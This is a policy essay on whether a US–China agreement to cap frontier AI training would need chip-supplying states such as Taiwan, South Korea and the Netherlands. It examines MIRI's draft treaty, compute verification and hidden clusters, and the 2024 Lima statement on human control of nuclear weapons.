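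If the United States cheated, it would probably need TSMC's help. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC's largest American customers are pressing for more production. Beijing might therefore want Taiwan and South Korea to promise not to supply chips for an American breach. It's hard to imagine either keeping that promise against the country that protects it, so the case for their membership is much stronger for restraining outsiders than for policing Washington.

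Using a chokepoint can also weaken it, because a supplier that refuses to sell gives its customers a reason to replace it. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by building up its own producers. Belfield accepts that his agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown supply chains, but points out that existing export controls already do so.

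### Information: whose records show how many chips exist

A cap is difficult to enforce if nobody knows how many chips there are. Belfield's registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. All are American except TSMC, which is Taiwanese, so this minimum version needs records from only one allied company. The need to count chips is therefore a much stronger reason to include Taiwan than to include Japan or the Netherlands.

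Suppose TSMC's records show that it made a million processors, and the known buyers account for 960,000. Inspectors would then know that 40,000 are missing. If those are H100s running at about 40% of their peak speed, each does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 17 hours.

Governments might get these records without giving Taiwan a seat. Nvidia knows how many chips it orders, and Washington could ask it. China has more reason to want TSMC's figures, because otherwise it would have to take the word of American companies about American chips. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that when the great powers can't verify each other's AI commitments, a capable middle power that both find credible can certify them. It calls countries such as South Korea, Singapore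 and India technological swing states. Beijing would see Taiwan as a poor candidate for that role, but South Korea might be a better one, since its memory makers would also have production records.

Allied records don't cover chips that China makes for itself. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but doesn't say who manufactures it, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Whatever the allies did, a complete count would need Chinese records, or at least inspections in China. Outsiders can estimate national shares without a treaty, as Epoch AI has, but such estimates can easily miss a cluster big enough to break a strict cap.

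A record of who bought a chip also doesn't show what the chip is being used for. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without something like the identity checks banks run on their customers. Cloud companies would have to do those checks, and most of the big ones are American.

### Consent: who pays without a vote

If two governments halt the growth of frontier AI, companies in other countries lose sales. TSMC took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $23.7 billion of it profit. Observer attributes much of the company's growth to AI. No other company matters as much to Taiwan's economy, and a strict cap would remove a large part of the demand for which TSMC is now building plants. South Korea's memory makers would face a similar loss of demand.

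A chip-supplying government might refuse to enforce a deal it had no part in making, or might enforce it slowly and leave the loopholes open. Tran describes delay, hedging and selective alignment as standard tactics for swing states that don't want to commit to either superpower. Brookings warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI exposes other countries to decisions made elsewhere. Liu wants the smaller states to combine their niche strengths to deter coercion by either superpower.

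These papers are mostly about trade, standards and access to technology. None of them gives an example of a state defying a cap on AI training, because there has never been one, so the claim that excluded states would cheat requires some extrapolation. The papers also disagree about how to use the chokepoints. Brookings says the allies should not use their positions in the supply chain to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid, whereas Liu wants to turn those positions into bargaining power.

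The chip controls are some evidence against the consent argument. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have helped to enforce a policy that Washington began largely on its own. But that policy hurt a rival that worried them too. Under a cap that both superpowers supported, the allies would have to give up sales to everyone, including the United States.

The argument also extends to countries that buy chips. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips, to resent limits on their purchases. If being burdened by the restrictions is enough to earn a vote, these states have a claim too. But they may accept less than a vote. MIRI proposes offering countries access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and giving poorer members help with technical work and monitoring costs.

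Taiwan is the hardest case because it is the most important supplier, but China regards it as part of its own territory and wouldn't sign a treaty with it as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and an AI agreement could perhaps do the same. Otherwise Taiwan would have to take on obligations through a side arrangement, probably with Washington, without formally being a member.

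### New chips and installed chips

Withholding chips limits what a country can build next but does little about the chips its companies already use. How much this matters depends on the agreement's goal and how long it has to last.

If the United States and China agreed to freeze frontier training for six months, either could break the freeze with chips it already owns, since both have large data centres in operation. Those chips would still work even if Taiwan closed every TSMC plant on the day the cheating began. For an agreement this short, inspections of existing data centres are much more useful than the cooperation of chipmakers.

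China's installed stock of AI chips is small compared with America's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. According to Epoch, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. But China's stock could still be large relative to a cap. At the speed assumed above, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

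Chipmakers become more important over a longer period. Belfield argues that nobody can usefully stockpile advanced chips, because newer ones make them uncompetitive within a few years or even months. MIRI adds that chips fail with use. If a fifth of a country's chips failed each year, about half would be left after three years and a tenth after ten. If no one sold replacements, a halt meant to last decades would eventually leave countries with few working chips.

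Belfield's point about obsolescence holds only while other countries keep upgrading. Countries outside the United States and China host about 18% of the world's AI compute. If they stopped receiving chips while American and Chinese compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, their share would fall to around 2% in two years. If the coalition stopped building too, their share would barely change, and only breakdowns would reduce what they could do. Cutting off supply therefore hurts an outsider more when the members are still racing than when they have agreed to stop.

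A two-party freeze on training can leave out the chip suppliers without much harm if it lasts a few months, but probably not if it lasts a year or more, unless it also limits new data centres. Compute is growing so fast that if both countries could go on buying chips, each could end a single year with several times the compute it started with.

Chokepoints help most in denying advanced AI to a third country, because most countries have few chips to begin with. That goal also suffers most when a supplier has not signed the agreement.

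### Whether domestic production will make the allies dispensable

The strongest reply to all this is that the chokepoints are temporary. If China learns to make its own lithography machines and memory, and the United States gets TSMC to move production to Arizona, the two superpowers won't need anyone else's factories. Chinese observers quoted in Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026) call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens its controls or relaxes them. (Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper.)

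Even if China becomes self-sufficient in chips, that would remove only one of the two reasons a coalition needs the allied suppliers. The allies could no longer punish China for cheating by cutting off its supply, but TSMC and SK Hynix could still sell to a third country. South Korea would therefore still have to refuse sales to outsiders, and as Chinese production rose, China would have to refuse them too.

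China may already be starting to export AI chips. Huawei is exploring sales in foreign markets including Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Chinese chips could weaken Belfield's five-member coalition even if they are worse than Nvidia's, as long as they are good enough for a buyer that the coalition has turned away.

**Chinese lithography**

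China has made real progress but remains far from EUV production. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, exhibited a prototype EUV light source without switching it on and claimed an output of more than 15 watts. ASML introduced sources of around 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. The true gap is probably wider. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, relaying a report by Tom's Hardware, says that Langdao seems to have measured the light where it is generated, while ASML measures it further along, after some has been lost.

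Langdao's light source is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer, among many other parts. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

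China is further along with the older technology, immersion DUV. It began producing its own machines in July 2026, for limited commercial use at first, as Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. Immersion DUV machines put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, and a fab can use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer several times. If China's machines prove reliable, the Dutch will lose some of their control over chips of that class well before they lose control over EUV.

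**Chinese fabrication and memory**

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's was almost fifteen times as much, though neither figure is for AI chips alone. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's shortage of advanced capacity a more immediate problem for China than chip design. ("7nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation, several behind TSMC's best.)

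Memory may be the tighter limit. Tom's Hardware reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, and the United States bars SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron from selling it to China. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading memory maker, is trying to produce HBM3E, but only 20% to 30% of its output works, against about 70% at SK Hynix. To get the same number of working stacks, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many as SK Hynix. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, interprets the decision to go ahead at such yields as a sign of how short China is of memory.

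CXMT is three to five years behind the leaders, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Tribune's *China's CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*. When CXMT started producing HBM3E, the Korean companies had already moved on to the next generation, HBM4. CXMT has the money to expand, having made a $19.6 billion profit in the first nine months of 2026, and is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai.

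The effect on finished chips is large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled, smuggled and lower-grade memory. With Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Most of Huawei's output this year therefore seems to depend on memory other than Chinese HBM, which suggests that South Korea's chokepoint still limits Huawei. Epoch expects the memory gap to narrow by 2030, after which the weaker performance of Huawei's chips would hold it back more.

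The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion, with Huawei's output falling from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. It also identifies US chip sales as a threat to the chokepoints. If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029, however strictly the allies enforced their own controls.

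Huawei's output can grow even as its share shrinks. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) puts Huawei's AI chip sales at about $12 billion for the year, up from $7.5 billion. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at one site in Inner Mongolia, mainly to run its models. Even if each chip did only a tenth of the work of an H100, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under two days. China therefore makes far too few chips to win a race with Nvidia's customers, but already more than enough to break a strict cap, and the allies can't prevent that by withholding exports.

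**American plants**

TSMC's move to the United States is further along. Its first Arizona fab makes chips including Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and in July 2026 the company raised its total American commitment to $265 billion, with at least four more fabs (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). The second fab should start mass production on TSMC's 2nm process in the third quarter of 2027 (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab*). TSMC plans to begin moving equipment into a third fab in September 2027 and is already preparing the site of a fourth (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

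TSMC is keeping most of its operations in Taiwan, where it has 13 of the nearly 20 plants it is developing. Its 2nm process entered mass production in late 2025, and Arizona will start nearly two years later. TSMC expects to have a newer process in production by 2028. The company once planned for six Arizona fabs to hold 30% of its capacity at 2nm and below. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, has said this target will be hard to reach, because Taiwan is expanding faster and the American plants face labour shortages and air-pollution rules, according to UDN's *台積電衝先進製程…台美大進擊 法人看好「技術領先、贏者全拿」優勢* (2026).

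The great majority of chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State* (2026) says that TSMC aims to offer the process in Arizona by 2029. TSMC's ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor should also help (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Until then, a chip made in the United States may still depend on Taiwan for the last step before it is usable.

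Moving the plants would also leave TSMC dependent on China and the Netherlands. Observer reports that TSMC is looking for equipment that uses fewer rare-earth components in case Chinese export restrictions interrupt the supply. The EUV machines in its most advanced fabs will come from the Netherlands wherever TSMC builds those fabs.

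## The middle position: two states decide and many are bound

An agreement can bind states that have no vote on it. The United States and China could keep the votes for themselves and still require the Netherlands to restrict ASML's exports and Taiwan to let inspectors into TSMC's plants. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 works this way and is much more detailed than the other proposals for a US–China deal. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, call the text an illustration and its numbers best guesses. They also accept that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence in 2025 to sign anything like it.

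### Who votes

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council that governs the treaty. The Council would act by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints, would track chips and coordinate inspections. Each Council member could also veto the Technical Body's decisions.

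The Director-General can act alone only when waiting would be dangerous. He or she may then immediately change the limits on training, the size of cluster that members must declare, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

The other members have very little say. They can recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. An amendment takes effect for everyone as soon as the United States and China agree on it, so a country could join under one set of rules and later be bound by another.

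A member state that objects can leave, but it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. For Taiwan, that would mean giving up TSMC's most valuable plants. The same terms apply to the United States and China, though it's hard to see who would make either of them comply.

In return, parties to the treaty that are not on the Council pay nothing toward the regular budget, because the Council's members cover all of it. Parties may also own or run large numbers of AI chips, which non-parties may not.

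Scher and colleagues argue that a two-member Council reflects where power lies and makes the treaty easier to adapt, because fewer states have to agree. They model it on the IAEA's governing board, though that board has 35 members. They expect the Council to grow, perhaps to include states with "specific leverage over AI development", a description that fits the Netherlands and South Korea well. But each new member would have a veto, which would make the treaty harder to adapt. Until it expands, the Council can invite selected countries to its debates and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote.

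The draft's solution for Taiwan is modelled on nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. A similar arrangement could let inspectors into TSMC without requiring China to recognise Taiwan as a state. It would also leave Taiwan with no obvious route to a Council seat.

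### How the halt would work

The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer has to show the Technical Body its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. If Mistral wanted to train a model in this range in France, for example, a Chinese inspector could stop it.

Developers trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit before mid-2025, and many of those are open-weight. The treaty therefore allows people to keep using all of these models but bans further training of more than 10^23 FLOP on any one of them. The Technical Body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

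To enforce these limits, members must move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and register it within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so clusters small enough to be exempt are too slow to be much use for a banned run. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely.

Inside the facilities, inspectors would use cameras and power readings, and rerun some of the declared work to check the operator's description of it. They could also slow the network connecting the chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so a slow network can prevent training while still letting the owner run existing models.

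Inspectors would follow each new chip from the fab through packaging and assembly to the data centre. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the Council could cap total production. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but they would need the Council's consensus to sell each other chipmaking equipment. ASML would therefore need Beijing's consent to deliver a lithography machine to TSMC's plants in Arizona, and Washington's consent to deliver one to SMIC.

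The treaty also restricts research, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that it has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without telling anybody.

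The ban covers more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The ban on better chips would hurt the supplier states most, because TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix depend on making each generation of products better than the last.

Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines to make them. They would also need the Technical Body's permission to buy other advanced chips, which the draft defines as anything made on a 28-nanometre process or better. That includes the processors in modern phones. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers or seize its chips, and as a last resort use military force.

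The United States and China could carry out much of this at home, but the last steps depend on other countries.

| Step | What the two could do alone | Whose cooperation they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ban runs above 10^24 FLOP | Enforce the ban on their own territory | Other countries with large data centres |
| Approve runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspect their own developers | Any country where a university or company has a few dozen chips |
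| Monitor clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Cover more than 80% of today's compute | Countries that host the rest |
| Track new chips from the factory | Monitor plants in the United States and China | Taiwan and South Korea |
| Restrict research | Cover most leading AI developers | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, for research on chips |
| Deny chips to outsiders | Withhold the chips their own companies design or make | Taiwan and South Korea for chips, the Netherlands and Japan for equipment |

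A halt meant to last for decades would need every step in the table, so the two could not run it without the suppliers.

### Starting with two

Scher and colleagues sketch a path to the full treaty as a possible scenario, not a recommendation. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The two governments then set up secure channels, tell each other in confidence where their data centres are, and give notice of very large training runs. Other countries can start making similar disclosures using the same forms.

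Next, the United States and China lead negotiations on actual limits and test inspection methods on each other. The treaty with worldwide obligations comes only after that. This order suits the politics because each step requires slightly more trust than the last, and the early steps need no vote in The Hague or Seoul.

But the longer confidence-building took, the more compute inspectors would have to find. If compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the world would have about 36 times as much after three years. MIRI wants governments to begin tracking chips in the opening stage, which would be difficult without TSMC's help.

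The work would speed up after the treaty took effect. Inspectors would start with clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, then monitor those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The rest would take two years. Because most chips are in a few large facilities, most would be monitored early.

### Whether it works without everyone

Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries" to be effective, so they guess that a US–China deal without global enforcement would last only a couple of years. But in a later post on countries that refuse to join, MIRI argues that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker", as long as the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

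These claims are mostly compatible, because a country can stay outside a treaty and still suffer its effects. The two-year guess is about a deal in which nobody stops the third country, whereas the post describes members who refuse to sell that country chips, monitor it and sabotage its work if necessary.

However, the post's conditions rule out a coalition of two because the most important factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. MIRI's position on membership is therefore close to that of people who want the chip suppliers included. MIRI agrees with the two-power view mainly on who should vote.

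The draft treaty and the post still differ on what counts as success. In the draft treaty, one reckless project anywhere would make the halt fail. In the post, MIRI concedes that a pause without global coverage can't eliminate the danger, and claims only that outsiders would move more slowly and that members would be more likely to notice them. That could buy several years, but it is a weaker promise than preventing superintelligence altogether.

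Countries outside the agreement can undermine it without building superintelligence themselves. Their companies could undercut member countries' firms, which have to pay for compliance, and those firms would then lobby their governments to leave the agreement. A member could hide forbidden work in a non-member's laboratories, and a few emigrating researchers could greatly strengthen a small programme. MIRI's remedies include import bans on outsiders' AI services, arrest for researchers who emigrate to continue banned work, and paid jobs in safer fields for those who stay.

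Better algorithms are probably the hardest problem for this plan. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage in compute. Algorithms have historically improved threefold a year, which would suggest a shorter time, but some of that progress came from the well-equipped American and Chinese laboratories whose research the treaty would stop. Nobody knows how quickly the rest of the world would progress without them.

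### The objection that the two could not check each other

Everything so far assumes that the United States and China could each tell whether the other was keeping its word. Some American analysts think they couldn't. The week before the Beijing summit of May 2026, R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advised Washington to talk but not to sign anything. R Street, a free-market think tank, approves of hotlines and regular contact between the two governments but objects to enforceable limits, citing two historical examples.

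The first is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. Japan pulled out in 1934 and began building without limits. R Street argues that by then the other countries had organised their navies around rules that Japan no longer accepted.

Its other example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, without the complying countries knowing. On this account, Japan gained by leaving openly, and the Soviet Union gained by cheating while it stayed in. R Street thinks an AI agreement would encourage both because AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage": a model's parameter count is a poor measure of its abilities, and a forbidden research programme looks just like a permitted one.

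The naval comparison is less one-sided than this. Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving the treaty, so the limits applied until the end of 1936 and its rivals had some warning. Scher and colleagues cite the same treaty as a useful precedent because its members declared their large warships and scrapped dozens of them to meet a numerical limit. Their draft counts chips and the FLOP used in training instead of tonnage, and R Street considers neither. These measures are worse than tonnage because the FLOP needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three every year, so the draft has to ban a whole branch of research to keep its limit from going out of date.

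The Soviet case shows that a signature won't restrain a government determined to cheat. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, so the case provides little evidence about a treaty that does. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is closer to a US–China deal, because it had two main parties and allowed inspections of missile sites for 13 years. The United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of a violation. Russia had tested the missile in question years after the inspections stopped, which suggests that they were useful and should have lasted longer.

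Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further than R Street. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American defence think tank, they claim that "Beijing intends to cheat". They expect American law to make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party ensures that Chinese companies don't. They add that China is behind in AI and would gain from any agreement that slowed the United States down.

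Their evidence about intentions comes mainly from China's record on trade agreements and from the behaviour of other countries, namely Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. That falls well short of showing what Chinese leaders plan to do. (A footnote discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the article's middle section, which contains the argument that nobody can inspect AI.)

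Still, a sensible agreement between rivals would assume that they might be right. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) looks at how the United States and China could check each other even if their governments spent billions of dollars on deception. Beijing has at least as much reason as Washington to worry about hidden compute, because 5% of the compute hosted in the United States would equal more than a third of China's.

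In the Versailles example, other governments knew that Germany was breaking the treaty and did nothing, so better inspections wouldn't have helped. If Washington or Beijing caught the other cheating on a training cap, its most credible response would be to start training again itself. The draft treaty leaves members' data centres running, so either state could do this quickly, but a cheat could start just as quickly.

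Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips and cloud access, and press American allies to do the same. They would extend the controls to chips already sold. Enforcing this would require knowing where those chips are, but they write elsewhere in the article that computing power is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". They also cite three men charged in Singapore with lying about where servers full of Nvidia chips were going. Tracing chips is difficult when the buyer's government does not want to help. A treaty would at least oblige that government to open its data centres, though it could still leave some out and lie about it.

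Some supporters of talks also have doubts about binding limits. Brookings supports the US–China dialogue but argues against treating it like an arms-control negotiation. It notes that Chris McGuire, the former White House official who would rather widen the American lead, wants an agreement that places some constraints on China and "modest constraints" on American AI. Brookings thinks the next round of talks can't deliver even a joint crisis mechanism with agreed red lines.

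### What inspectors could find

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites can detect the transmission lines, and inspectors could visit aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity to check that they aren't hiding data centres.

The number of missing chips also sets a rough, very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Many of the other 4.5 million are probably traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. According to the paper, a secret facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal but can't be ruled out.

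Whether this is good enough depends on the cap. The table below shows Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long a hidden cluster would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, and those times multiplied by 100 for a looser cap of 10^26. Scher and colleagues assume low-precision arithmetic, which makes an H100 about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier examples. The last column summarises their view of how easily governments could find each cluster and includes the caution from *How to Catch a GPU*.

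| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | High, but not certain |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 4 months | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Low |

A thousand hidden chips could exceed the strict cap in under two weeks, and nobody is sure that inspectors would find them. R Street's pessimism therefore seems reasonable for the strict cap, which MIRI proposes. Under the looser cap, a violator would need either a cluster big enough to attract attention or several years without being detected. But a looser cap permits more capable models, and Scher and colleagues chose a low one because nobody can predict how large a model must be to be dangerous.

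Inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining methods so that each covers the others' weak points. It also notes that an honest operator who runs the same model twice may get slightly different results, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the operator lied. The report also considers how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, which would be particularly important in a country without independent courts.

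Dodge and Hochberg, like Jack Goldsmith, point out that one model can do both harmful and useful work. The draft treaty mostly avoids this difficulty by limiting how developers train models rather than how people use them. That works only while running existing models is fairly safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence.

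This judgement may already be out of date. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter Amodo, reports that leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. It argues that verification technology could let the United States and China slow down together without relying on trust alone. If existing models can do much of the research, inspectors would have to monitor the models' daily use as well as new training, which would be far more intrusive.

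### What a third party could add

The draft treaty is weakest where the two powers have to inspect each other. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consensus, so the United States and China, which have the most chips, can each veto an inspection of their own territory. France and Japan have no such veto. The inspected country also has to approve the inspectors. MIRI modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

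The treaty compensates for the veto over inspections by letting Washington and Beijing each run their own verification with spies and satellites, and by giving both everything the Technical Body learns. Vetoing an inspection would also look suspicious, but a government might do it to protect a military secret unrelated to AI training, and the other side could not tell whether that was the reason.

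Neutral inspectors could make refusals less common. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security, and that a rival who helped design the monitoring equipment could build in a hidden flaw and use it to fake compliance. An inspector from Switzerland or Singapore, for example, would have less use for either country's secrets, although each side would have to believe the inspector wasn't working for the other.

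Restricting inspectors' instruments can limit what they learn, whatever their nationality. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed planes over each other's territory using only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the plane first or supply its own. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the monitoring tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them. They consider verification research one of the safer areas for rivals to collaborate on, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their Joint Verification Experiment on nuclear testing.

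A third party could also settle disputes over facts. A two-member Council that acts by consensus can't find either member guilty unless that member agrees. A neutral body couldn't force a superpower to comply, but other governments could use its report to justify sanctions without relying on American or Chinese intelligence.

The chip trade already has one outside check. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that each shipment of H200 chips to China had to pass verification by an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States. That may reassure Washington about what is being shipped, but it doesn't show how the chips are used after delivery. Beijing would also hardly accept an American laboratory as neutral in verifying compliance with a treaty.

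Production and sales records from Taiwan and South Korea would help account for the roughly one million missing chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check samples of sales data instead of demanding every record, which would make it easier for companies to cooperate. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips through a supplier that kept accounts, unless it used smugglers or Chinese factories.

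Third countries could also host the chips. The draft mentions moving important AI infrastructure to countries that could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. It also mentions giving the United States and China switches that permanently disable each other's clusters. Either idea would address R Street's worry that a partner might leave, as Japan did, because the partner would lose its chips. But hosting would give the third country a lot of power over both superpowers, and the United States would have to move far more chips than China.

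## The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the agreements that followed

The United States and China have a short record of actual agreements on AI. The first came after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, when the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". No other government took part, so this one-sentence agreement is an example of a two-party arrangement in practice.

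### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi had agreed a year earlier, at a summit in Woodside, California, that their governments should work on the risks of AI. Relations were recovering from a low point. China had cut off senior military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. It resumed them only after the Woodside summit.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side, and the foreign ministry department that handles North America led the Chinese side. Beijing chose that department rather than the one that handles arms control, so it apparently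 saw the meeting as part of managing relations with Washington. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their industry.

The two countries cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. Those resolutions were about making AI safe and sharing its benefits, and contained no specific requests for either military.

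The sentence on nuclear weapons took longer. Jake Sullivan said in 2026 that it had taken more than a year. At his press briefing in Lima, he had said little about how the two sides reached it, except that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside". A reporter reminded him that China had recently refused to endorse a similar text at a September 2024 conference on military AI in Seoul. Around 60 countries supported that text, which called for human control and involvement in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons.

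China declined a commitment at a meeting of many governments, then accepted a related one two months later with the United States alone. This is probably the best evidence that two parties can agree where many can't. But the Lima sentence also committed China to less than the Seoul text would have, since it left out the word "informing" and everything that word covers. China may have accepted it because fewer governments were involved, because the commitment was smaller, or for both reasons.

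Sullivan told reporters that nobody was about to give an AI system control of nuclear weapons. He was concerned about a longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He called human control a good place to start and said it would be up to China whether to take further steps. China's official summary of the meeting repeated the commitment to human control, so both governments had stated it publicly.

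Donald Trump had won the US presidential election eleven days earlier. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked him whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

### What the sentence covers

A decision to use nuclear weapons comes in the middle of a longer process. Satellites and radars look for signs of an attack, officers assess what the sensors show, and advisers give the leader options. After the leader decides, communication systems carry the order to the crews, who launch the weapons at targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. AI could do some of the work at every step.

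| Step | What AI might do | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Judge whether sensor readings show an attack | No |
| Advice | Rank the leader's options | No |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch | Yes |
| Transmission | Route the order to the crews | Unclear |
| Targeting | Select or update targets | Unclear, but probably not |

The warning step has already come close to causing a disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false and told his superiors so. Petrov had no power to launch anything, so a government could replace the person in his job with an AI system and still say it was keeping the Lima commitment.

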